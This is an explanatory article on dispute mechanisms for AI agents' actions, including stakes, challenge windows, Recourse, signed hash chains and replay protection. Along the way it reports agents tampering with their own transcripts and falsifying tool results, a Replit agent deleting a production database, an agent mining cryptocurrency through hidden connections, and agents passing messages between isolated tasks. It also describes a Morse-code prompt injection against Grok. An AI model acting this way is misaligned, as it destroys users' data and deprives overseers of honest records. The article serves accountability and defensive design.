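# Challenging the actions of AI agents: stakes, signature checks and time limits

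## How an agent's action is challenged

An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that acts for someone by calling software tools to do things like send emails, edit databases or make payments. Some systems let the agent act first and rely on optimistic verification, which accepts a result or an action as valid unless someone disputes it within a set time. The agent provider, which runs the agent and is financially responsible for its actions, locks up money in advance. A challenger deposits a smaller sum and loses it if the challenge fails. If the challenge succeeds, the challenger collects from the provider's money.

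For example, a purchasing agent may be allowed to pay only merchants on an approved list, and at most $1,000 per payment. If it pays $800 to a merchant that is not on the list, it breaks the first rule even though the amount is within the limit.

### Why recourse after the fact

Providers try to stop harmful payments before they happen, using approval prompts, permission systems and sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit what an agent can reach). In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) say they think these safeguards matter but doubt that they will ever catch everything, and they collect cases where no safeguard stopped the agent. A coding agent from Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze. An agent named Lobstar Wilde, asked by a stranger for about $320 in cryptocurrency, sent its entire holding, worth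 about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. An attacker got the chatbot Grok to decode a transfer instruction hidden in Morse code and pass it to a bot with access to a wallet, and the bot sent tokens worth about $150,000.

The injured party in such a case has fairly poor options. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms of mid-2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, subject to exceptions, so a small customer with a large loss recovers little. Replit's chief executive promised the affected user a refund, but as a matter of goodwill. Claims also need human review, which is slow, and may depend on logs held by the provider the claim is against. The claimant can't simply rely on the agent's own account either. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the Hugging Face platform. METR found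 agents researching ways to tamper with their own transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

Card payments are a partial exception. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer cited in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, says that legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulation. It is unclear how far this protects a buyer whose agent paid a genuine merchant that the buyer had not approved, and card rules do not apply when an agent pays in cryptocurrency.

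### One dispute from start to finish

Hua and colleagues' system includes a ready-made rule for payments to unapproved merchants or above a cap, so the $800 payment can be traced through the system step by step.

The parties first need to keep the promise and the money somewhere the provider cannot secretly change them. A public ledger, usually a blockchain such as Ethereum, is a record shared by many computers that anyone can read and nobody can rewrite. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Here the contract holds the money in escrow, which means that it keeps the money as a third party until some condition settles who gets it.

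The provider registers the rule as a small program that reads the record of a session (one run of interactions between the agent and a user) and returns "satisfied" or "violated". It returns "violated" as soon as the record contains a payment to a merchant that isn't on the approved list or a payment of more than $1,000. The provider puts a hash of the program and a hash of its settings, including the merchant list, on the ledger. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same one. The provider can therefore keep the list private, but if it later added the merchant that was paid, the settings would no longer match the hash on the ledger.

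The provider next puts up a stake, which is money it can lose if a challenge succeeds. Taking some or all of the stake after a successful challenge is called slashing. The provider also sets a payout for each proven violation, and the stake must cover at least one payout. For example, the payout might be $1,000 and the stake $10,000, though the prototype uses ether, Ethereum's currency.

When a session opens, the recording software creates a pair of keys for digital signatures. The private key signs messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a message was signed with that private key and hasn't been altered since. The provider registers the public key on the ledger. After the agent pays the $800, the software records the tool it called, the merchant and amount, and the result. It then hashes the record so far, signs the hash and sends it to the user. This signed hash,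 called a checkpoint, fixes the session's record up to that point. The full record stays with the provider because it may contain private data, but the software publishes checkpoints on the ledger at intervals.

By this stage the payment has gone through, with no attempt to block it. The user reviews the month's purchases, sees a merchant that should not be there, and files a challenge naming the session and the rule they believe was broken. They attach the newest checkpoint and a challenge bond, a deposit they forfeit if they lose. The bond is meant to discourage people from filing baseless claims in the hope that the provider will fail to defend itself. The contract checks the checkpoint's signature and sets aside $1,000 of the stake for this claim. In this system, only the session's registered user can file a challenge. Other designs let any watcher, meaning anyone who checks actions,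 file one.

An adjudicator decides the challenge. In the prototype, this is an independent party that both sides trust. The provider must send the adjudicator the session record and the merchant list within three days. The adjudicator hashes what it receives, compares the results with the hashes on the ledger and with the user's checkpoint, and then runs the rule. The merchant is not in M, so the result is "violated", whatever the agent's reason for paying. A provider that sends nothing, or sends a record that does not match, loses just as if the adjudicator had found a violation. The provider still holds its own logs, but it can no longer escape the penalty for a violation by withholding or editing them.

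The contract then pays the user $1,000 and returns the bond. If the merchant had been on the list, the bond would have gone to the provider and the $1,000 would have gone back into the stake. The payout does not depend on the size of the loss. The merchant keeps the $800 unless it chooses to refund it, so the user ends up $200 ahead. If the agent had sent $50,000, the user would still have received only $1,000.

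Finality is the point after which the system will no longer reverse an action or reopen its settlement. The settlement is final once the contract marks this session and this rule as resolved, because the contract pays at most once for that pair and takes no further claims on it. The payment may have become final weeks earlier. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the irreversibility of confirmed transactions as a main reason why connecting agents to blockchains is riskier than connecting them to ordinary web services.

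### Two kinds of challenge window

The challenge window is the period in which someone can dispute an action or claim. People use the term for two quite different arrangements.

In one design, the action is delayed so that others can challenge it first. The standard example is the optimistic rollup, a system that processes transactions away from a main blockchain and posts the results there. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant posting a new result and putting a stake behind it. The result takes effect only after a challenge period, typically a week, during which a competing participant can dispute it by putting up its own stake. The loser forfeits its stake, the winner gets part of it as compensation, and the system discards any result that no longer has a stake behind it. If a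 purchasing agent worked this way and issued an instruction to pay $800, the merchant would receive nothing until the challenge period ended, and a successful challenge would cancel the instruction.

In the other arrangement, the action takes effect at once and the window governs only compensation. The system of Hua and colleagues works this way. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes another such system, a protocol called Recourse. Its deadlines apply to the claim, and the window "does not block the agent". The agent can take a new action only if the provider's locked money covers all open exposure plus the largest payout that action could trigger. With $10,000 locked and a maximum payout of $1,000 per action, the agent can have ten actions exposed at once, and an eleventh has to wait until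 money is freed.

Waiting makes sense for results that can sit for a week and that the system can discard with little loss, but it makes an agent much less useful for routine purchases such as printer paper. However, only a window before the action can protect against harm that money does not repair. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore exclude data leaks and irreversible transfers from their system, whatever payout a contract names, and want a hard block or human approval for those instead. A strict reading of this rule would exclude the $800 payment if the agent made it in cryptocurrency with no way to get it back. Hua and colleagues' system would cover that payment because it pays a fixed sum for a broken promise. Recourse first tries to undo the damage and then pays for the measured remainder, so it needs something it can undo or measure. A buyer who hears only that an agent's payments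 are "open to challenge for seven days" still needs to know whether the merchant gets the money on the first day or the eighth, and what a successful challenge would pay.

### From outsourced computation to agents

The methods for challenging an agent's action are older than AI agents and come from the problem of trusting someone else's computer. In refereed delegation of computation, a party with little computing power gives a job to several stronger machines, and if their answers differ, a referee works out which one is right without redoing the whole job. Capretto and colleagues build on this idea for their fraud proofs, which are evidence that lets an adjudicator establish that a disputed claim is false. Truebit applied the approach to blockchains, using deposits to give people a reason to check. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, their own system, Truebit and the fraud proofs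 of rollups all assume that at least one party with a financial motive is watching each class of claim.

Optimistic rollups then put the idea into practice. Capretto and colleagues list Arbitrum One, Base and OP Mainnet as the most prominent. Cartesi's *Introduction* to its rollup describes the common pattern, in which the system treats a posted result as correct by default. In a dispute, both sides post bonds and narrow their disagreement to a single step of computation, which the main blockchain then runs.

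A rollup dispute concerns a computation with exactly one right answer, so running it again settles the matter. But a language model, as Algithami notes, can give different outputs on identical inputs, so running the purchasing agent a second time would show little about whether the first payment was allowed. The agent systems of 2026 therefore limit disputes to whether a recorded action broke a rule, which is again a computation with one answer, and leave aside whether the agent decided well.

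I think the price of this move is easy to underrate.

In a rollup, the main blockchain holds the inputs to the disputed computation, where everyone can read them. A payment to a merchant happens elsewhere, so software has to record it truthfully before there is anything to dispute. Hua and colleagues assume that the provider has installed their recording software correctly and that the agent cannot bypass it. Their contract also runs on Base, which is itself a rollup, so both kinds of window apply. The agent's payment takes effect at once, while the results of the ledger that holds the claim against it stay open to challenge for a time.

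### ERC-8004 and what it leaves out

The nearest thing to a common standard for offering such a promise to strangers is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), proposed in August 2025. An ERC is a proposed convention for smart contracts on Ethereum, and this one defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent identifier that points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry collects feedback from clients. The validation registry lets someone acting for an agent ask a named validator to check a piece of work, and the validator answers with a number from 0 to 100.

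The standard would give the purchasing agent a stable identity to attach a claim to and a public place to post the adjudicator's finding, but it would not provide a dispute process. In the later text on Ethereum's site, only an agent's owner or operator may request validation, so the buyer with the $800 complaint could not request it. The standard does not cover payments and leaves incentives and slashing outside the registry's scope, so it prescribes no stake, challenge bond or payout.

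ERC-8004 deliberately prescribes no incentives or penalties, but others can add their own. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004* on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one participant argued that a bond without a way to decide disputes gives too little security for most applications, and that any single bond scheme written into the standard would suit too few of them. A developer in the same thread describes AgentChain, a service in which a worker locks collateral behind a computing result and any watcher can dispute the result, though this is the builder's own account. A follow-on draft, ERC-8294, would let a network of validators respond in place of a single address. It also prescribes no incentives or penalties, according to 林 (2026), in *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*.

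The status of ERC-8004 is a little unclear. Its official page still listed it as "Draft" at the end of April 2026. By June, *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a standard that depends on it, was listed as "Final", which suggests but does not establish that ERC-8004 has also advanced beyond "Draft".

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the standard on three blockchains from its launch on Ethereum on January 29, 2026 to May 13. They counted more than 170,000 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Depending on the chain, only 3% to 15% had a valid description file and at least one live service. The validation registry, the part closest to a dispute system, had no confirmed deployment on any of the three main networks. Client feedback was therefore the only signal of trust. They found that someone could fabricate or destroy a reputation at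 a median cost of about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

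## Choosing which actions can be challenged

A buyer who is unhappy with the purchasing agent may make any of three claims. In a wrong-model claim, the buyer says the provider ran a different model from the one it agreed to run. In a broken-rule claim, the buyer says the agent did something a stated rule forbids, such as paying an unlisted merchant. In a poor-work claim, the buyer says the agent followed every rule but did the job badly, for example by buying overpriced paper from an approved merchant. These claims need different evidence, so a designer has to decide which to accept before working out stakes or deadlines.

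### What a proof about the model leaves open

A provider that charges per token saves money if it secretly serves a smaller model than the one it advertises, as the Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* points out. A cryptographic proof of every step of the computation can rule this out, but takes around 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full proof with a spot check. The server commits to the value of every artificial neuron it computed while producing the answer. The client picks a random neuron in the output layer, asks for its value and the values that fed into it, and recomputes it using the agreed model's weights. The client then picks one of the feeding neurons and repeats the check, layer by layer,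 back to the input. In the paper's experiments, a server that had run a very different model always failed at least one of these checks. Proving takes milliseconds, but the guarantee only covers substitutes whose behaviour differs substantially from the agreed model's.

Even a perfect proof of this kind would not help the buyer with the $800 complaint. It would establish that the agreed model, given a certain input, produces a certain output. If that output is an instruction to pay an unlisted merchant, the proof merely confirms that the right model gave the forbidden instruction. The reverse can happen too, since a provider may swap in a cheaper model that only ever pays approved merchants. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, builds this gap into its assumptions. It puts the chance that a hash check catches a substituted output at nearly 1, and the chance that it catches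 a correctly formatted output with the wrong meaning at nearly 0. (These are inputs for setting stakes, not measurements.)

Proofs that a safety check ran have the same limit. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run an agent and a public guardrail, a program that screens what the agent does, inside isolated hardware that signs a statement of which code ran. Their verification caught every simulated attempt to alter the guardrail, the statement or the response. But one of the guardrails they used recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer can study the public code for ways around it. Jin, Duan and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

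Broken rules differ from poor work in what anyone can establish afterwards. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that a system can predict whether a payment will stay within budget and later confirm whether it did. It can also estimate whether the payment is what the user wanted, but it can never confirm this, because only the user knows. Feedback after the event is a poor substitute because people judge a decision by how it turned out. Bhatia and Neuman also criticise the name of Verifiable Intent, an open standard from Mastercard and Google that ties agent purchases to a person's authorisation, for suggesting that the standard verifies what the buyer meant. What it soundly binds is the amount, the merchant and the time window.

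A buyer can turn some claims of poor work into claims of a broken rule by writing down what they want in advance, such as a maximum price per box of paper. Hua and colleagues accept only claims that a rule written in advance was broken. They call a rule objective if a program can check it, such as never sending money to a particular account number, and subjective if it needs interpretation, such as never sending money to people the user dislikes.

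### Which effects a system can compensate

A valid complaint still leaves the question of what the system can do about the harm. Bindschaedler and colleagues sort actions into three classes for Recourse:

- Reversible actions have a reliable undo, such as a change to a file whose earlier versions the system keeps. The software undoes them and no money needs to change hands.
- Compensable actions cause harm within a known area that agreed evidence can measure and the locked money can reimburse. An overly broad deletion followed by a restore from a backup is an example.
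- Excluded actions include data theft, public leaks, irreversible transfers and effects in the physical world.

The $800 payment could fall into any of these classes, depending on how the agent pays. A pending charge that the provider can cancel is reversible. A completed card payment may be compensable if there is a dependable refund process. A cryptocurrency transfer to a stranger is excluded.

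Leaks stay excluded whatever payout cap the contract sets. A $1,000 cap would make the provider's liability predictable, but it wouldn't limit the customer's loss. If an agent publishes a customer list, no recovery step can retrieve the copies, and nobody could have credibly estimated the damage in advance. This reasoning fits leaks better than transfers. The direct loss from an $800 cryptocurrency payment is known exactly, but Recourse has no way to recover the money.

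Classifying an action is harder than the list suggests. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the full earlier state, the party restoring it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes on a five-level scale for 536 agent tools. When one of them reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo. This suggests that parties may well dispute an action's class unless the contract fixes it beforehand, although the review was not an independent measure of accuracy.

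Restoring can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy of the whole file always erased any later edits by a colleague. Recourse requires that the side effects of a recovery step fall within the losses the contract covers. If a database restore wiped out an hour of good orders, that loss would therefore have to count towards the payout.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a scale similar to these classes and traces it to the saga pattern of 1987, which pairs each step of a long database operation with a compensating step. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that few agent systems can undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment or deletion already carried out.

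### The test before the action

Recourse checks a contract before the agent acts and checks the incident after something goes wrong. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' main example, a contract lets an agent delete rows within one named schema (a group of database tables). The recovery step restores the data from a snapshot, or saved copy. The payout depends on the number of rows lost and the downtime, up to a maximum of $1,000. The provider locks up $10,000.

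The system admits the contract only if it can verify six conditions:

1. **Closed scope.** All the side effects of a deletion stay within the named schema. If deleting a row also triggered an email to a customer, this condition would fail.
2. **Working recovery.** A sufficiently recent snapshot exists, the provider will keep it long enough, and the system has permission to restore it.
3. **Named evidence.** The contract lists which records will prove the action and the recovery, and who must sign them.
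4. **Measurable loss.** The contract covers only harm that someone can repair and measure, such as missing rows. Damage to the customer's reputation would not qualify.
5. **A complete payout rule.** The rule gives an amount for every valid recovery outcome, including a partial or failed restore.
6. **Enough money.** The locked sum covers the most the provider could owe under the contract at one time.

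A contract that fails any of these conditions is ineligible, so nobody can make a claim under it. To meet the conditions, the parties must settle most of what they might later argue about before either knows who will benefit.

### The test after the action

Suppose the agent has to remove expired test accounts and also deletes live accounts in the same schema. The recovery step runs first and restores most of the rows. The system then checks whether the signed records and the contract alone are enough to calculate compensation for the rest. If they are, Bindschaedler and colleagues call the claim objectively settleable. To qualify, a claim must meet seven conditions, in addition to the contract being eligible.

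| Condition | The deletion passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | the records show a deletion within the named schema | Exclusion |
| Remaining loss | the lost rows are within the loss the contract covers | Exclusion |
| No excluded harm | no data leaked and nothing irreversible left the system | Exclusion |
| Evidence | the database provider signed the record and it has the agreed format | Arbitration |
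| Recovery | a record of the restore arrived by the deadline | Arbitration |
| Computable payout | the row count and downtime are valid inputs to the payout rule | Arbitration |
| Collateral | the locked money covers the maximum payout | Arbitration |

If every condition holds, the claim takes the optimistic route and succeeds unless someone disputes it in time. In arbitration, an adjudicator decides how much to pay, up to the contract's cap and only for the kinds of loss the contract covers. Excluded incidents fall outside Recourse.

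The split makes sense because a missing signature or a late restore leaves doubt about a loss the parties agreed to cover, and an adjudicator can resolve that doubt. The parties never agreed to cover leaks, and better evidence would not change that.

The system checks for exclusions before it checks the evidence. If the agent had deleted the accounts and also posted them on a public website, the leak would exclude the whole incident, even though the deletion alone would have qualified for a payout.

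Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the routing by introducing one fault at a time. A stale snapshot, a missing provider signature, a hidden record of the earlier data and a subjective payout rule each led to arbitration. A leak to downstream systems and a loss above the cap each led to exclusion. Every fault took the expected route, but the same team wrote the conditions, the routing code and the expected answers, so the test mainly shows that the code follows the design.

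Two people labelled the ten test cases beforehand and at first agreed on only eight. They disagreed about a partly failed recovery and a loss above the cap, and the design is unclear on both. The payout rule must already give an amount for a partial restore, so it is hard to see why a properly recorded one should need arbitration. Under the team's loss accounting, a customer receives the smallest of the remaining loss, the scheduled payout and the locked money, which implies that someone who loses $5,000 under a $1,000 cap still gets something. But the routing test excludes losses above the cap. A customer would want to know before signing whether they would receive $1,000 or nothing.

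### Five kinds of rule

Hua and colleagues require much less, only a rule that a program can check against the session record. They write the check as φ(T; θ), where φ is the checking program, or predicate, T is the record, and θ is the set of parameters the provider chooses. They list five types of predicate.

| Type | What the rule requires | What the provider sets |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Each destructive call has prior permission that covers it | The tools that need permission |
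| Scope | Each checked action stays within its permitted targets and conditions | The tools, targets and conditions |
| Payment | Each payment goes to an approved merchant and stays under the cap | The payment tools, merchant list and cap |
| Recipients | Each outgoing message or file goes only to permitted recipients | The outgoing tools and permitted recipients |
| Action limits | Counts, running totals and repeated calls stay within limits | The tools, limits and what counts as a repeat |

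The purchasing agent's rule is of the payment type and has three parameters. K is the set of tools that can make payments, M is the list of approved merchants, and c is the cap of $1,000. The predicate is then:

φ(T; K, M, c) = "violated" if T contains a payment through a tool in K where the merchant is not in M or the amount is more than c, and "satisfied" otherwise.

Writing the rule out like this shows what it misses. If K lists only the dedicated payment tool, the predicate isn't applied when the agent pays by filling in a checkout page in a browser. If the agent splits a $1,600 invoice from an approved merchant into two $800 payments, both are allowed, and only an action-limits rule on the running total would catch them.

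The rule can also flag actions that the user approved. If a buyer tells the agent in the chat to pay a new supplier, the payment still counts as a violation unless something adds the supplier to M. When Hua and colleagues tested their system, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed in her address. The system flagged the email because her address was not on the structured list. A provider that offers this kind of promise needs to let users approve exceptions in a form the software can record as data.

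### Where the rules stop working

Hua and colleagues also reviewed public accounts of nine incidents to see which rules could have applied. They did not run their system on the incidents, so the results show what it could cover if the provider had set it up properly.

The deletion of the Replit customer's production database fits the authorization rule well. The provider would have had to declare the database tool destructive and record each call to it. The adjudicator could then look for an earlier approval of a call with the same tool and inputs, and would find none. Approval to delete one table would not cover deleting another. Nobody would need to establish why the agent deleted the database or how much the data was worth.

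Shell commands are much harder because a shell runs whatever text the agent types, and the record contains that text and the reported result but not necessarily everything the command changed. In one incident, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the path to a user's home directory wrong and ran a command that deletes everything in a folder. An authorization rule could require the user to approve the exact command. But if the user approved it expecting it to clear out temporary files, the command would satisfy the rule even though it deleted the user's files.

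Better analysis of the command text cannot always show what a command will do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes a proof that no automatic filter can block every dangerous program and only dangerous ones, if danger depends in any non-trivial way on what the programs do. A finite list of forbidden commands also fails, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs. These results concern predicting what a program will do before it runs, but a challenge comes afterwards, when software that records which files disappeared could show what happened. The provider has to install that software before the incident, and a promise about deleted files means little without it.

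The same weakness appears in other incidents. An OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to an alignment director at Meta. She thought it had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. An authorization rule could flag each deletion if the agent used an email tool, but only the unapproved shell command if it used a shell. Alibaba's ROME agent opened a hidden network connection and used computing power to mine cryptocurrency. A scope rule could catch the connection if a tool recorded the destination, but not if the agent opened it inside a shell.

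To catch some incidents, a rule must distinguish between different actions at the same destination. OpenAI agents used a repository meant for downloading software to pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. A list of permitted destinations would not have caught this, because the repository was on the list. The rule would have to let agents read from the repository but not write to it.

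Hua and colleagues found no suitable rule for the ninth incident. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library. A maintainer rejected it, and the agent then published a critical article that he called a "hit piece". A record could prove that the agent published the article, but deciding whether it is defamatory requires judgement. The provider could still promise that the agent will publish nothing without approval. That would give the maintainer's complaint some basis, but the challenge would be about the unapproved publication, and the payout would be the same for a harmless article.

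### Paying for a loss or for a broken promise

Irreversibility is only part of the reason the two systems treat the $800 payment differently. Recourse covers permitted actions that go wrong. If its contract defined the scope as payments to merchants in M, the system should refuse the $800 payment in advance, and if the payment went through anyway, the scope condition would exclude the buyer's claim. In Hua and colleagues' system, the buyer is entitled to the money because the merchant is not in M. A buyer who assumed that "scope" worked the same way in both systems would misjudge what Recourse covers.

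A fixed payout also makes it possible to cover leaks, because checking the recipients rule requires only a record of where the data went. But a fixed payout is closer to a penalty than to compensation. If the unlisted merchant delivers good paper at a fair price, the buyer still collects $1,000. A customer whose business collapses after a leak could collect the same amount. Recourse would pay the buyer nothing because there is no remaining loss, and the customer nothing because it excludes leaks.

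Bindschaedler and colleagues' objection to covering irreversible harm therefore doesn't really apply to fixed penalties, which aren't meant to measure the harm. Their advice to block such actions or require human approval still applies, because no payout brings back leaked data. Combining human approval with a fixed penalty would make sense for a purchasing agent that pays in cryptocurrency. The system would ask the buyer before any payment to a merchant outside M, and the fixed payout would apply if the agent paid without asking.

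## Signing and recording actions as evidence

An adjudicator with a true record of the session can easily check the $800 payment against the merchant list. But the agent provider keeps that record and loses $1,000 if the payment is in it, so it has a reason to leave the payment out. Signatures and hashes make it much harder for the provider to change the record later, though they do less to show that the record was true when it was made.

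### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed exactly this message. It doesn't prove that the message is true or complete, or that the signer had permission to act. If the recording software signs a record of an $80 payment to an approved merchant, the money may still have gone to someone else, the agent may have made another payment that the software never recorded, and the buyer may not have agreed to either payment.

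The value of a signature also depends on who holds the key. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, borrow the security term nonrepudiation, which classically means that a party cannot later deny sending or receiving a message. They want an independent service to sign researchers' results, because researchers who held the key could sign whatever they liked. A provider that holds the key could do the same, so a signed record that shows nothing wrong is weak evidence in the provider's favour. But the provider can hardly disown a signed record that shows a forbidden payment.

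Some systems use a shared secret instead of a key pair. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' tool calls, protects each user message with an HMAC, a code computed from the message and a secret key. The same key is used to create and check the code. Outsiders without the key can't forge messages, but an adjudicator can't tell which of the two key holders wrote one. Resolving a dispute between a buyer and a provider therefore requires a key pair whose private key only one of them holds.

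### Five checks on a signed message

A replay is the reuse of a genuine signed message somewhere it doesn't belong. Before relying on a signed record or approval, a dispute system should check the following, in this order:

1. The provider registered the signing key before the session began. In Hua and colleagues' system, the agent can't call any tool until the session's public key is on the ledger. Without this check, a provider could wait for a complaint, create a new key pair and sign a fresh record that leaves out the $800 payment. A dishonest buyer could just as easily invent a key and sign a payment that never happened.

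2. The signature fits both the message and the registered key. If nobody checks this, anyone who handles the record can change $800 to $80 or replace the merchant's name.

3. The message names this ledger, this contract and this session. Cronian and Johnson warn that someone could take a signed request that doesn't identify its ledger and replay it on another one, possibly causing a duplicate payment. A loose checkpoint would hurt the provider. If the provider used one key for every session and signed only hashes, a buyer could attach March's checkpoint to a claim about April. April's record would never match it, so the provider would lose. Besides using a separate key for each session, Hua and colleagues' software signs the ledger, contract address and session identifier along with the hash.

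4. The message's number is new. A nonce is a value that a system accepts only once. If the system doesn't remember which nonces it has seen, anyone with a copy of the buyer's approval for one $800 payment can submit it again. *aiAuthZ* puts a single-use nonce and a time limit on every user message. Sequence numbers also reveal gaps, since a user whose software holds checkpoint 11 and next receives checkpoint 13 knows that one is missing.

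5. The authorization was in force and covers these exact arguments. Hua and colleagues' adjudicator accepts an approval only if it came before the call and names the same session, action, tool and inputs. Otherwise an approval to pay an approved merchant $200 could excuse an $800 payment to a stranger, and an approval obtained on Tuesday could excuse a payment made on Monday.

### Typed messages and contract wallets

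Signing algorithms work on strings of bytes, so software first has to turn a message such as "pay this merchant $800" into bytes. If two different messages turn into the same bytes, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Ethereum's original signing method had this flaw because a user could sign either a transaction or an arbitrary string, and the string could be the exact encoding of a transaction.

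Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, in *EIP 712*, set out a standard way to sign messages with named fields. A payment approval might have this type, where an address is an Ethereum account and a uint256 is a whole number:

Payment(address merchant, uint256 amount, uint256 nonce)

The wallet then signs this hash:

H(prefix ‖ domainSeparator ‖ H(typeHash ‖ encodedValues))

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces end to end. The prefix is two fixed bytes that mark a typed message. The typeHash is a hash of the type description, and the encoded values are the merchant, amount and nonce. The domain separator is a hash of details about where the signature is meant to be valid, which can include the application's name and version, the ledger's identifying number and the address of the contract that will check the signature. Changing any of these details changes the final hash, so a signature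 made for one contract fails at another. The wallet can also show the buyer the merchant and amount instead of an unreadable string.

However, designers choose which of these details to include, and a signature that follows EIP-712 can still work on a second ledger if its designer left out the ledger's number. The standard also provides no replay protection. Bloemen and colleagues leave it to each application to reject repeated messages or make them harmless, so the nonce in the example does nothing unless the application keeps track of used nonces. In Recourse, Bindschaedler and colleagues use EIP-712 to sign receipts, each of which records one action and its result.

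A company may keep its money in a wallet that is itself a smart contract, which can require two of three officers to approve a payment. Such a contract has no private key. *EIP-1271*, a guide on Ethereum's website, explains that a verifier can instead check a signature by calling the contract's isValidSignature function with the hash and the signature. The contract returns a fixed value if it accepts them. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP 1271* adds that this call should not be able to change anything on the ledger.

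According to a later Ethereum Improvement Proposal that quotes the standard, the result of a signature check can depend on the time, the contract's current state or the signer's level of authority. A wallet could therefore accept an officer's signature on the day of the payment and reject it on the day of the challenge, perhaps because the company has since revoked the officer's key. A dispute system that accepts these signatures should check them with the wallet before the agent acts and record the result. The same proposal notes that a contract can't sign under the standard until it is deployed.

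### When a fresh approval repeats an old one

A nonce stops anyone from using one approval twice, but an agent may obtain a second approval for the same decision. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this semantic replay. In their example, a user confirms one $500 transfer and the system issues a single-use token, a digital permit for it. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent asks again, the system issues a new token, and the money goes out twice, even though both tokens were valid and the agent used each only once.

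Xu and colleagues tested how readily agents repeat high-risk actions when the outcome is uncertain. They ran three families of models on 282 actions with four kinds of uncertainty, for 10,152 runs in all. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8% of the runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. Every run included one of these uncertainties, so the figures don't measure how often agents would repeat an action in normal use.

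The team's system, CapLease, keeps track of the user's decision instead of the token. It describes an authorization as

α = (σ, e, b)

where σ is the action, including the user, the operation, its complete arguments and its target, e is the user's confirmation, and b is the number of times the action may happen. A database holds one entry for each combination of σ and e, so a second request for the same decision returns the existing entry. Each permitted use goes from "issued" to "prepared" to "committed". The database lets only one request move a use to "prepared", even if several agents try at once.

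CapLease then sends the payment with an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries. A payment service that supports such keys recognises the repeat and returns the first result without paying again. If the service ignores the key, CapLease still limits how many uses it admits but can't rule out a double payment after a crash. Xu and colleagues tested such a service and found that it did produce duplicates.

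Four earlier authorization systems each let the agent obtain a fresh permit in all 282 test workflows, although one of them, SUDP, blocked reuse of the same permit. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same entries as CapLease did just as well as CapLease, so the protection comes from keeping a record of the decision and has little to do with the permit's format. The results also depend on correct inputs. When the testers mislabelled tools that make changes as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action.

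Other designers have reached similar conclusions. In *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, a paper about publishing, Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) say that proposals for AI agents are rapidly converging on permission that covers one exact action and can be used only once.

A challenge might not recover a duplicate payment. As with the split invoice, two $800 payments to an approved merchant each satisfy the payment rule, so the provider would also have to promise a limit on repeated calls or a separate approval for each payment.

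### The signed hash chain

A signed approval covers one action, but a challenge concerns a whole session. In Hua and colleagues' system, the recording software links the session's records into a hash chain, in which each hash depends on the one before. If s is the session identifier and Tₙ is record number n, the chain is:

h₀ = H("VAI record chain v1" ‖ s)

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ H(Tₙ))

The hash chain's starting value contains the session identifier, so records from another session produce a different chain even if their contents are identical. The signed checkpoint after each record contains the newest hash and its number. The user's software keeps a checkpoint only if the signature is valid, the number follows the last one and the hash extends the last hash.

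Suppose the purchasing agent searches for paper, gets a quote and then pays.

| Step | What happens | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The session opens | h₀ = H("VAI record chain v1" ‖ s) |
| Record 1 | The agent searches for paper | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ H(T₁)) |
| Record 2 | The agent gets a quote | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ H(T₂)) |
| Before record 3 | The agent is about to pay $800 | p₃ = H(h₂ ‖ H("VAI intent v1" ‖ tool, arguments, call ID)) |
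| Record 3 | The payment tool returns a result | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ H(T₃)) |

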